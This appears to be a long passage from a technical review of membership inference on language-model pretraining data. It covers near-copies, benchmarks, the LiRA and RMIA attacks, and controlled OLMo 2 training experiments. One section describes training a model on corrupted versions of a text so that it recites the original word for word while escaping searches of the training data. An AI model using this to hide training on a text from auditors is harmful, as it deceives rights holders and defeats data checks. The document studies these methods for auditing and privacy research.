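In a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured the value of a near-copy as a fraction of an exact copy. They found how many exact copies would give the same AUC as a set of near-copies, then divided that number by the number of near-copies. In the models they compared, a near-copy was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy with 10% of its tokens replaced, and 0.13 to 0.19 with half replaced. Shared wording accounted for nearly all of this value, as near-copies whose replacements preserved the meaning were worth only slightly more than those with random replacements.

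By that measure, two near-copies with a tenth of their tokens changed count for more than one exact copy. A model could therefore retain a stronger trace of a held-out page with two such near-copies in the corpus than of a member that appeared once and resembles nothing else. Near-copies are common even after duplicate documents have been removed. In SlimPajama, a web corpus deduplicated in this way, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 that differed in about a tenth of their tokens. The experiments used planted sequences and extra training on existing models, so the fractions may not hold exactly for ordinary pages in a long pretraining run.

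### Completing text that was removed

Near-copies can make a model reproduce a text even after its developer has deleted it from the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of its training documents and collected the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model had about 152,000 such cases. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

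The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When Liu and colleagues also deleted passages that shared any five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the models could complete about 1%. They searched the original corpus for a random sample of the sequences that models could still complete and found near-copies of every one. After the strictest deletion, the sequences that models could still complete were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

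A model could already recite these sequences, so they are far from typical. A partial replication in *Train Once, Answer All* found that many such sequences were software licences and other boilerplate. The risk of confusion is much smaller for a page that appears nowhere else.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit the gap. They took recent texts that the models couldn't have seen and created up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, for example by replacing half the tokens at random. After brief training on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word. A developer who searched the training data for long stretches of the original would have found nothing.

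### Whether exact membership is the right question

There is a good case for keeping the exact definition, because it gives a definite answer that anyone with the corpus can check, and a licence dispute may concern one particular file. Any looser definition needs a rule for how much resemblance is enough. Liu and colleagues argue that no single length of shared sequence works as that rule, because a long one misses near-copies and a short one counts texts that share only a common phrase.

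The argument against testing for exact membership is that it can miss what people want to find out. Duan and colleagues give the example of a confidential plan to launch a product in a certain quarter, which a paraphrase would leak just as badly. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* calls exact membership "a blurred target" because a lightly edited member may keep the sensitive information but no longer match the training text. A novelist whose book entered the corpus through a pirated scan full of text-recognition errors would also get the answer "not a member", even though the model had trained on nearly every sentence.

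Under the exact definition, the tester would compare the model with one trained on the same data minus this file. Under the looser definition, the second model's training data would also lack everything that closely resembles the file. When near-copies are plentiful, removing one file changes almost nothing, so a score near zero is correct under the exact definition but badly misleading for the novelist. Most people who ask about membership probably want the looser comparison. Researchers mostly use the exact definition because they can check its labels, and they try to keep near-copies out of the non-members.

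### Scores near chance

Duan and colleagues released their random-split benchmark as MIMIR. They applied five scores to members and non-members from seven parts of the Pile, after removing only the non-members with very high overlap. Across models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, no AUC exceeded 0.6 outside GitHub. Over the Pile as a whole, the plain loss reached an AUC of 0.513 on the largest model, and the best of the five scores, which uses a second model, reached 0.558.

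On GitHub code, zlib reached an AUC of 0.690 with the same model and up to 0.717 with a smaller one. This exception may not reflect memory, because Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier scored 0.68 on the same GitHub texts. So much code overlaps with the training data that even the mild filter left mainly unusual files as non-members. Meeus and colleagues also ran five newer attacks on MIMIR without GitHub, and none did significantly better than guessing.

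Wang and colleagues avoided filtering in CheckMIABench by using the order of training. Because the training program shuffles the corpus, text from before a checkpoint has the same mixture of sources and dates as text from after it. They took Pythia models from just before the end of the first epoch and used text the models had already seen as members and text still to come as non-members. Classifiers that didn't use the model had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505.

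Six membership scores, including the loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and ReCaLL, did no better. Their AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly above 0.5. (The largest is the Pythia model with doubtful documentation, so its results may mean little.)

A result like this has limited precision. With n texts in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about

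1/√(6n)

which is 0.013 for 1,000 texts. The AUC of 0.51 expected from a loss reduction of 0.02 would be within the noise, and it would take about 5,000 texts in each group to put it two standard errors above chance. So Wang and colleagues' result rules out strong detection on typical text, but it is what one would expect if each exposure left a small trace.

Other tests may also find what these scores miss. Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.767 by comparing a model with a nearly identical one, which shows that text seen during mid-training can leave a trace. Wang and colleagues mention work in which attackers with many extra pretrained models succeeded on pretraining data too. Even when the average is near chance, a small group of texts may be easy to detect.

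When someone has only one short passage and the tested model's probabilities, the choice among published scores makes little difference on ordinary pretraining text, and a positive result is weak evidence that the model trained on the passage. A negative result is also a weak defence for a developer, because a passage can score like a non-member even if the model trained on it.

### Matching texts one source at a time

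*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thorough attempt at matching. Its benchmark uses the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, and covers nine sources from pretraining, mid-training and post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems).

They first chose non-members from the same sources as the training data, keeping only texts with less than 20% of their 13-token sequences in the training corpus. The average overlap was 5.3%. Where OLMo's developers had selected text by quality, they used non-members that had just missed the cutoff and members that had just passed it. They then searched for the set of members that best matched the non-members in word frequencies and, where known, dates, with the same number of texts and nearly the same number of tokens. A bag-of-words classifier distinguished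 members from non-members at about chance level, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every source.

Among 18 methods tested on instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the best overall AUC was 0.68. Zlib reached it without labelled examples, and a version of CAMIA reached it with them. When that version of CAMIA was trained on eight sources and tested on the remaining one, its AUC fell to 0.61, so what it learned was partly specific to each source. Min-K%++ scored 0.56, lower than the simpler Min-K% at 0.66. On pretraining text alone, DC-PDD had the best average AUC, 0.61.

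A few collections of mathematics problems account for much of the overall figure. The table averages the eight methods that had an overall AUC of at least 0.60.

| Text | Stage | Copies of each member | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Web pages about mathematics | Pretraining | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Python code | Pretraining | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| General web pages | Pretraining | 9.0 | 0.62 |
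| Java code | Pretraining | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Stack Overflow posts | Mid-training | 6.0 | 0.61 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | Mid-training | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K with worked reasoning | Post-training | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| Harder mathematics problems with worked reasoning | Post-training | 1.5 | 0.74 |

The AUCs for the three training stages differ by 0.17 with the three sets of curated problems included, but by only 0.06 without them. Shi, Xiang and colleagues conclude that the kind of text matters more than the stage. The number of exact copies doesn't explain the pattern, since general web pages had nine copies each and were still hard to detect. Near-copies might explain it, because developers often generate variations on existing problems to get more training data, and by Shilov and colleagues' measure each variation would count as part of an exposure.

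However, curated mathematics isn't always easy to detect. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) ran their own post-training on more than two million examples and held out a random set for each task. The best method had an average AUC of 0.529, and mathematics was no easier to detect than the other tasks.

The pretraining AUC of 0.62 for general web pages comes from pages with an average of nine copies, so it isn't the AUC for a page the model saw once. The filter also removed non-members that had very similar texts in the corpus but kept members that did, and those similar texts can make a member easier to detect. Each group contained only about 150 to 270 pretraining texts per source, so any single AUC has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03.

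Larger models were easier to test, but most of the improvement came by 13 billion parameters. For the same eight or so methods, the average AUC rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, and then by only 0.01 at 32 billion. The improvement slowed partly because some scores were already close to the maximum of 1. With the largest model, zlib reached 0.99 on the school mathematics problems. On pretraining text, the average over all methods was still rising, from 0.55 to 0.57, though a change that small could be chance.

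The same team then dropped the matching for seven of the nine sources. They kept the non-members and drew the members at random, fixing only the number of texts and tokens. Every method's AUC changed significantly on at least three sources, and the largest change was 0.42. The changes went in both directions. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the plain loss rose by 0.29 while that of zlib fell by 0.31, although both scores use the same loss. No single correction would therefore turn a result from an unmatched benchmark into a fair one.

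## Comparing the model with others trained without the passage

Membership scores that use only the tested model do little better than guessing on ordinary pretraining text. Either the scores are bad at detecting the trace left by one exposure, or that trace is too small for any test to detect reliably. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which explanation is right. They used one of the strongest known attacks, which compares the tested model with many others, some trained with the passage and some without it. If even that attack did badly, an improved single-model score would be unlikely to do much better.

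### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues developed this attack, known as LiRA, for image classifiers. It replaces the likelihood ratio for the whole model, which nobody can compute, with one for a single number, the passage's loss:

1. Collect a pool of texts and train many reference models, each on a random half of the pool and otherwise in the same way as the tested model.
2. For a given passage, separate the reference models that trained on it (the "in" models) from those that didn't (the "out" models).
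3. Compute the passage's loss under every reference model. Fit one bell curve to the "in" losses and another to the "out" losses, which takes a mean and a variance for each.
4. Compute the passage's loss L under the tested model, and divide the height of the "in" curve at L by the height of the "out" curve:

Λ = p_in(L) / p_out(L)

5. Declare the passage a member if Λ exceeds a threshold, which the tester sets using known non-members.

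Suppose a passage has an average loss of 3.00 nats per token under the "out" models and 2.98 under the "in" models, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both groups. If its loss under the tested model is 2.97, Λ is about 1.6, which is weak evidence of membership. An easier passage with averages of 2.00 and 1.98, the same standard deviation, and a loss of 1.97 would get the same Λ. LiRA compares a passage's loss only with other models' losses on the same passage, so differences in difficulty between passages don't affect the result, but variation between training runs still does. With these invented figures, the separation is 0.02/0.03, or 0.67, and the AUC is 0.68, compared with 0.51 for the plain loss in the earlier example.

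The example also shows why the attack needs so many models. With four models in each group, the estimated gap between the two averages has a standard error of 0.021, as large as the gap. It falls to 0.005 with 64 models in each group.

The tester can use the same reference models for every text in the pool, because each model is trained on a random half of the pool and so about half of the models have seen any given text. Testing a passage from outside the pool takes more computation, since the tester has to train new "in" models for it. The offline version of LiRA avoids this by using only "out" models and measuring how unusual the tested model's loss would be among theirs. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) treats LiRA as the main benchmark for attacks of this kind and notes that the version with "in" models gives a stronger signal but requires more computation.

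*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. In the example, that ratio is 3.00/2.98, or about 1.007, and one-epoch training generally keeps it close to 1.

### Getting by with fewer models

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduced the number of models by making more use of other texts. Their attack, RMIA, starts with the ratio

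r(x) = p(x | θ) / p(x)

where p(x | θ) is the tested model's probability for the passage x, and p(x) is the average probability under the reference models. It then computes the same ratio for many comparison texts z from the same population. The membership score is the share of them for which

r(x) / r(z) ≥ γ

where γ is a constant of 1 or slightly more. If the tested model is simply better than the reference models, the ratio rises for every text, and the comparison with z cancels the improvement. RMIA also needs only an average from the reference models, which takes fewer of them to estimate than LiRA's separate curves. With "out" models alone, it scales p(x) up to allow for the missing "in" models.

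On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, RMIA had an AUC of 0.686 with a single reference model, compared with 0.532 for offline LiRA. With 254 reference models, half of them "in" models, RMIA and LiRA were almost equal, at 0.723 and 0.720. RMIA can work with fewer reference models, but it needs many comparison examples. Zarifzadeh and colleagues needed about 2,500, a tenth as many as in the training set, to come close to the best result, and a tenth of a pretraining corpus is an enormous amount of text.

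Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, removed most of this cost. RMIA's score is a count, so with 100 comparison texts it can take only 101 values, and many texts tie for the top score. Their version, InfoRMIA, replaces the count with a continuous quantity:

log r(x) + Σ p(z) log(p(z) / p(z | θ))

The sum is over the comparison texts, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. For one tested model, the sum is the same for every candidate passage, so it doesn't affect their ranking. With one reference model, ranking passages by InfoRMIA therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the reference model's total loss on each passage minus the tested model's.

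Both attacks, InfoRMIA and RMIA, were tested on GPT-2 models fine-tuned for one epoch on news articles, with one reference model. The AUCs were nearly the same, 0.843 for InfoRMIA and 0.839 for RMIA. But at a 1% false positive rate, InfoRMIA detected 23% of members and RMIA detected none, probably because of ties in its scores. These figures are high for a single epoch, but fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining and ends soon after the model has seen each article.

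### Four thousand small models

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models built like GPT-2, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on text from the web corpus C4. Earlier studies of strong attacks on language models had used fewer than 100,000 training texts, while theirs used up to 50 million, drawn from a pool of 100 million. Most attacks used 128 reference models, about half of which had been trained on any given text.

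They first compared LiRA with RMIA on a model with 140 million parameters. With four "in" and four "out" models, RMIA did better, with an AUC of 0.643 against 0.594. With 64 of each, LiRA did better, with 0.678 against 0.658, so they used LiRA from then on. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling the number from 128 to 256 raised LiRA's AUC by only 0.2%, compared with 7.6% for going from 8 to 64.

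The main experiment trained each model for one epoch on the Chinchilla amount of data, 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | AUC of LiRA after one epoch |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

All of these are above chance, so one pass leaves a trace that a test can detect. But by the bell-curve formula, the best corresponds to detecting only about 6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, and the worst to between 1% and 2%.

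Hayes and colleagues expected roughly the same result at every size, because the data grew in proportion to the model. The averaging example also implies this, since separation there depends on the ratio of parameters to texts. Hayes and colleagues have no firm explanation for why the results rose and fell across sizes. Training settings may matter as much as size. In another experiment, with substantially different learning rates, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of only 0.573 after one epoch. But changing the shape of the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

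The averaging formula also predicts a much larger separation than the one measured. The 140-million-parameter model trained on about 7 million texts, or one for every 20 parameters, so the formula predicts a separation of √20, or about 4.5. The measured AUC of 0.683 corresponds to a separation of 0.67, about a seventh of that. Most of the information that the parameters could hold about a text, according to the formula, is either missing from them or not reflected in the loss.

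### More data, more passes

When the amount of data was fixed at about 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently easier to attack. The smallest model had about 100 times as much data per parameter as the largest, so this result fits the dilution explanation.

When 140-million-parameter models were trained for one epoch on datasets of 50,000 to 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large datasets. It was probably low for the smallest datasets because 50,000 texts contain only about 20 million tokens, and after so little training the model may not have learned enough to pick up what is particular to a text. Detection in the Pythia checkpoints also started near chance.

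A second pass had a large effect. Hayes and colleagues trained one 44-million-parameter model for a single epoch and another for two epochs on half the data, so both trained on the same total number of tokens. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744, although detection at very low false-positive rates didn't improve. Separation rose from 0.43 to 0.93, a factor of 2.1. Under the square-root rule, halving the dataset would account for a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for the second exposure.

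Training for more epochs made members even easier to detect, especially with little data. With 7 million texts, LiRA's score on the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. With about 500,000 texts, it rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and from the thirteenth epoch on LiRA identified members almost perfectly. Since the attack works very well when training leaves a strong trace, its modest results after one epoch are probably not due to a fault in the method.

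Removing duplicates from C4 lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.683 to 0.680, but this was a mild test because the procedure removed just 4% of the corpus.

### Which texts stand out

In the 140-million-parameter model, LiRA's average chance of recognising a text the model had trained on was close to 50% for texts from most of the run, and rose only for those seen towards the end. Longer texts, which give more tokens to average over, were also easier to detect. So were texts with more distinctive words, just as unusual items were easier to detect in the averaging example.

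Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members. About 500 would be expected by chance, because half of the pool were members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, evidence of the same strength would mean that about 2.4% of the top-scoring texts were members.

These texts were also nearly impossible to extract. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was 0.67%, or about once in 150 attempts. For most of the texts, both members and non-members, it was around 10⁻⁴⁴ or less.

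### The same data in a different order

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether LiRA would classify a text the same way if the developer repeated the training run. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that determined the order of the batches. They attacked every copy with the same reference models. The AUC hardly varied, with a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007, but the classifications of many individual texts changed between copies.

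If the attack flags a text in a share θ of the runs, two randomly chosen runs disagree about it with probability

2θ(1 − θ)

This flip rate is 0 when every run gives the same decision and 0.5 when the decision behaves like a coin toss. At a 2% false positive rate, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the decisions on 18.4% of members from coin tosses. For 39.8% of members the flip rate was at least 0.4, so LiRA flagged each of them in 28% to 72% of the runs. Batch order may be part of the cause, because a text that comes late in one run can come early in another, where its effect on the model has faded by the end of training.

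A flag on such a text is real evidence of membership, though a second training run on the same data could easily have produced the opposite decision. Hayes and colleagues go a little too far when they treat a correct flag as a lucky draw and not reliable evidence. Members and non-members were random halves of one pool, so both halves should contain about the same share of these texts. LiRA flagged 2% of non-members overall. Even if all of those flags fell on these texts, which make up 18.4% of the total, LiRA would flag them only 11% of the time when they were non-members, compared with about 50% when they were members. A flag would therefore multiply the odds of membership by at least 4.6.

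### Whether this is an upper bound

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can achieve, which is mostly right as a practical guide. They knew exactly how the tested model had been trained, had perfectly matched members and non-members, and used so many reference models that adding more made almost no difference. A tester with only the loss from one model has much less information. If someone reports an AUC of 0.9 for a score based on that loss, on ordinary text after one epoch, a mismatch between members and non-members is a more likely explanation than a better score.

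LiRA's performance isn't a mathematical limit on detection. A likelihood ratio is guaranteed to give the best possible test only when it uses the probability of everything the tester can observe, and LiRA reduces all of that to one loss per text. When Hayes and colleagues replaced the loss with the model's raw outputs before their conversion to probabilities, averaged over the text, the AUC fell from 0.678 to 0.576. Some other statistic might do better than the loss, and the model's weights contain far more information than either.

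Tao and Shokri also built a version of InfoRMIA that scores each token separately and averages the results, but on the fine-tuned news models its AUC was 0.836, slightly below the 0.843 for whole texts. A closer reference model may be more useful. Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.767 with a nearly identical model, which is higher than any result in the table above.

The experiments were also limited in scale. Their largest model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while the smaller Olmo 3 model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 850 tokens per parameter. If separation were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training tokens per parameter, an AUC of 0.68 would drop to 0.53. Nobody has tested this by running LiRA with 128 reference models at that size, and the results in the table are too irregular to extrapolate from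 reliably.

Both explanations for weak detection are therefore partly correct. LiRA detects a trace where single-model scores detect almost nothing, so those scores miss much of it. But the trace in the loss is also small compared with the variation between training runs, and correcting for the passage's difficulty doesn't remove that variation.

### Where an outsider would find a reference model

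Hayes and colleagues could train suitable reference models because they had designed the tested ones. An outsider would need the developer's architecture, training recipe and a sample of similar data, and developers often publish none of these. Training 128 full-size reference models would also be prohibitively expensive, because each costs as much to train as the tested model. The developer might be able to afford this, but doesn't need to because it can check its own training data.

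The alternative is to use a model that already exists, but each obvious choice has a problem:

- Another company's model may have trained on the same web page. Its loss on the passage is then lower too, and subtracting it removes some or all of the trace.
- A smaller model from the same family usually trained on the same corpus, so it has the same problem.
- A model from before the passage was written can't have trained on it. But it also doesn't know the names and events of the years since, so a recent passage will look suspiciously easy for the newer model whether or not that model trained on it.
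- A model with a different mixture of data will be better at some kinds of text and worse at others. If the reference model is 0.05 nats per token worse at legal prose, every legal text gains more than twice the assumed advantage of one exposure.

In tests on image classifiers, Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that every attack got worse when they trained the reference models on a different collection of images from the target model's, although RMIA worsened less than LiRA. A lack of well-matched reference models also helps explain why Duan and colleagues did little better than chance on the Pile when they scored passages by comparing the model with a second one.

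Tao and Shokri agree that perfect reference models aren't available for pretrained language models. For the Pythia family they used a 160-million-parameter Pythia checkpoint saved after a single training step, which worked better than later checkpoints. Such a model has learned almost nothing and gives nearly the same probability to every token, so it can't show which passages are difficult. With equal reference probabilities, their score for each token reduces to

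log p(xₜ) − (1/V) Σ log p(v)

where the sum runs over all V tokens in the vocabulary and both terms come from the tested model. It was among the strongest scores on the MIMIR benchmark, but with this reference model it is in effect another single-model score.

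## One exposure measured in two nearly identical training runs

An outsider can train an almost ideal reference model for OLMo 2 1B, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published its data, code, checkpoints and training order. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last part of its pretraining with a few thousand documents swapped in, then compared the result with Ai2's own run, which had trained on nearly all the same data but not those documents.

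### Repeating the last stage

Ai2 pretrained OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, for about one epoch on 4 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on 50 billion tokens, according to its model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*. Half of the mid-training text is selected web pages, and the rest is academic writing, questions and answers, instructions and mathematics. Mid-training takes 23,852 steps, each on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero.

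A number called the seed determines the order of the chunks. Banaei and colleagues started from the checkpoint that Ai2 saved just before mid-training, used the same seed, and replaced 24,081 of the 12.2 million chunks with their own documents. The inserted text came to 67.3 million tokens, or 0.135% of the total. This gave them a treated model to compare with the control, Ai2's run. The two runs differ in the replaced chunks and in some technical details, such as the number of processors.

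The documents were mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. Banaei and colleagues grouped documents of each kind by length, sorted them by how well the model predicted them before mid-training, and paired adjacent documents. For each of the 7,814 pairs, they flipped a coin to choose which document to insert. Members and non-members therefore differed only by chance, which no benchmark built after training can guarantee.

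The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, with one copy of each member inserted. To check that the documents were new, the team searched all the pretraining and mid-training data for runs of 40 or more words that also appeared in them, and replaced 156 documents with such overlaps. Paraphrases and shorter overlaps may remain.

If LL is the average log-probability per token, the gain of a document d is

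gain(d) = LL(d | treated model) − LL(d | control)

and the effect of training on a document is its gain minus the gain of its partner. The partner's gain shows how much the document would probably have improved anyway, because the treated model trained on thousands of other inserted texts.

### A small effect in most pairs

The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token, with a standard error of 0.0004. That makes a typical token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. To check that this wasn't luck, Banaei and colleagues reversed the sign of each pair's difference at random 100,000 times and never got an average as large as the real one.

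The standard deviation of the effect across pairs was 0.0309, larger than the average effect. If the differences followed a bell curve, only 76% would be positive. The actual share was higher, which suggests that most pairs lie fairly close to the average and a few extreme pairs account for much of the spread.

A tester judging a single document has no coin-flip partner to compare it with, so the tester must compare its gain with the gains of non-members. This comparison gives an AUC of 0.767. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test catches 3.8% of members, well below the roughly 10% expected from bell-curve scores with the same AUC. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it catches 0.19%, about twice what guessing would catch.

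Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual members while keeping the expected share of wrong identifications below 5%. They couldn't identify any from the gain alone, even when half of the candidates were members.

They then divided each document's gain by an estimate of its standard error:

standardized ratio = gain / (s / √T)

Here s is the standard deviation of the token-by-token differences between the two models, and T is the number of effectively independent tokens, since neighbouring tokens tend to vary together. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.778, but the detection rate at 1% false positives rose to 8.8%. This score could correctly identify 54 of the 4,832 members, along with 3 non-members, when half of the candidates were members, but essentially none when one candidate in twenty was a member.

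The gain was the prespecified score, while the standardized ratio was introduced later, so the ratio's advantage needs confirmation on other data. The ratio also favours long documents, because their averages are more precise. Of the 427 members it detected, 399 were arXiv papers.

### Why forum posts are easier than papers

The arXiv non-members largely determine the single threshold. Using a separate threshold for each kind of document raises the detection rate to 16.5% for the plain gain and 31.4% for the standardized ratio. The table gives the results for the plain gain.

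| Documents | Pairs | Average effect (nats per token) | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange posts | 1,000 | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Wikipedia pages missing from the training data | 600 | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| Wikipedia pages created later | 1,000 | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
| arXiv papers | 1,982 | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |
| Opening parts of arXiv papers | 250 | 0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% |

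Training on a forum post has about the same effect per token as training on a paper, but posts are easier to detect because their gains vary less. By the bell-curve formula, the posts' AUC of 0.962 and effect of 0.0251 nats imply a standard deviation of about 0.010 nats, compared with 0.028 for papers.

Chance differences between tokens account for only 9% of the variance between papers, compared with 45% for the shorter Wikipedia and Stack Exchange texts. Using more text therefore stops helping at some point. For papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and the rest of the paper added almost nothing.

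The treated model also improved on papers that were not inserted, by 0.0421 nats per token on average, nearly twice the effect of training on the paper itself. It improved by 0.0107 on Wikipedia pages that were not inserted and by 0.0066 on such Stack Exchange posts. Papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, so the treated model most likely became better at arXiv papers in general, and at some much more than others. Banaei and colleagues can't rule out that the technical differences between the two runs caused part of the improvement.

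Papers may therefore look harder to detect here than they would if the two models differed in only one paper. But an outsider's reference model would also have been trained on different related documents, so this variation is a realistic obstacle. The separate thresholds are also harder to use, because the tester must know the document's kind and have non-members of that kind. Each threshold also depends on only a few texts.

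The size of the effect also depends on the form of the text. In a smaller experiment, the treated model trained on text taken from the LaTeX source of papers, the code used to typeset them. Banaei and colleagues found that the effect was only about 35% as large on text extracted from the PDFs, with a wide margin of error (10% to 53%). A publisher who tests a PDF version could therefore miss much of the evidence if the developer used the source files.

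### What the model reveals on its own

Without the control, scores barely separate members from non-members. On the same documents, the AUC was 0.519 for the plain loss, 0.517 for zlib, 0.527 for Min-K% and 0.559 for Min-K%++. The best single-model score, which Banaei and colleagues call "surprise", reached 0.566. It is the model's entropy minus its loss, averaged over all tokens. None of these scores identified more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. With over 4,800 documents in each group, an AUC of 0.52 is probably better than chance, but it is too low to be useful for judging one document.

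Min-K%++ beat Min-K% here, but Min-K% did better on the OLMo-Detect benchmark, including on the model with 1 billion parameters, where it scored 0.61 against 0.54. Shi and colleagues suggest that adjusting each token's score for the model's predictions removes some of the evidence that a passage was in the training data.

A difference in matching could also explain the reversal, because OLMo-Detect doesn't match members and non-members on difficulty. If its members happen to be slightly easier to predict, Min-K% gains an advantage, while Min-K%++ corrects for much of the difference. Banaei and colleagues matched on difficulty, so Min-K% has no such advantage in their data.

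The two studies also used different texts, and OLMo-Detect tested models after instruction tuning. Most of Min-K%++'s advantage in the new experiment came from arXiv papers, where it scored 0.613 and Min-K% scored 0.537. On Stack Exchange posts they were nearly equal, at 0.525 and 0.513. An outsider therefore can't assume that the method that did better on one benchmark will also do better on another collection of texts.

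The order of the two scores reverses again when the tester has the control and combines each score with the gain. Adding Min-K% raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.816, but adding Min-K%++ lowered it to 0.665. A correction that helps without a reference model can evidently add noise when the reference has already removed the effect of difficulty.

### How close the reference has to be

Nobody outside the experiment would have the exact control, so Banaei and colleagues repeated the comparison with two weaker reference models. One was the checkpoint from just before mid-training, which anyone can download. The other came from an exploratory Ai2 run that used the same mid-training data in a different order.

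| Reference model | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 0.27 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 0.68 |
| Exact control | 0.767 | 3.8% | 0.71 |

The standardized effect is the average difference between partners divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For the exact control it is 0.0221/0.0309, or about 0.71.

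The earlier checkpoint is a poor reference because it lacks everything the model learned in mid-training, and that learning helped some documents more than others. The run with a different order did almost as well as the exact control. On text that neither had trained on, the two differed by an average of 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. That variation accounts for about 12% of the variance in the effect.

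This is compatible with the finding by Hayes and colleagues that changing the order of the batches reversed many individual decisions, because their models saw the data in a different order from the first step. Ai2's two runs shared all 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and differed only in the order of the last 1% or so. A separately pretrained reference model would probably differ from the tested model much more than these two runs differ from each other.

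Even the run with a different order requires the developer's exact data mixture. An outsider who reconstructed that mixture from a published description would do worse, though the experiment can't measure how much worse.

### Thirteen pairs

A standardized effect of 0.71 is too small to decide reliably whether one document was in the training data, but it is large enough to test a small collection. Suppose a tester has n documents that may have been in the training data, each matched with one that was not, and averages the n differences in gain. If the differences have standard deviation σ, their average has a standard error of σ/√n.

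A one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm rejects the hypothesis of no training when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the true average sat exactly at that line, the test would succeed only half the time. For an 80% chance of success, it has to lie a further 0.842 standard errors above the line. The average difference in standard errors is the standardized effect times √n, so

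0.71 · √n = 1.645 + 0.842

n = (2.487 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

The tester therefore needs 13 pairs. Banaei and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs at random from their results, and the test succeeded in 81% of the draws. With the standardized ratio, 7 pairs were enough.

The number of pairs needed rises with the inverse square of the effect. It is 14 for the reference model with a different data order and 87 for the checkpoint from before mid-training.

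These small numbers depend on comparing the papers with similar non-members. Banaei and colleagues also compared groups of 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data against non-members from Stack Exchange, and the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. The treated model had improved at papers in general, and the test counted this improvement as evidence of membership. Adding more papers would have made the wrong result more certain.

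### Fading hidden by the learning rate

At the end of mid-training, documents inserted early were nearly as detectable as documents inserted late. Over the first 90% of the run, inserting a document 1,000 steps later raised the final effect by only 0.00036 nats per token. Someone with only the finished model could conclude that it had forgotten almost nothing.

Banaei and colleagues scored every document with intermediate checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. The difference in scores between partners stayed near zero until the insertion, then jumped and later shrank.

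| When the document was inserted | Highest measured effect | Share left at the end | Effect left (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

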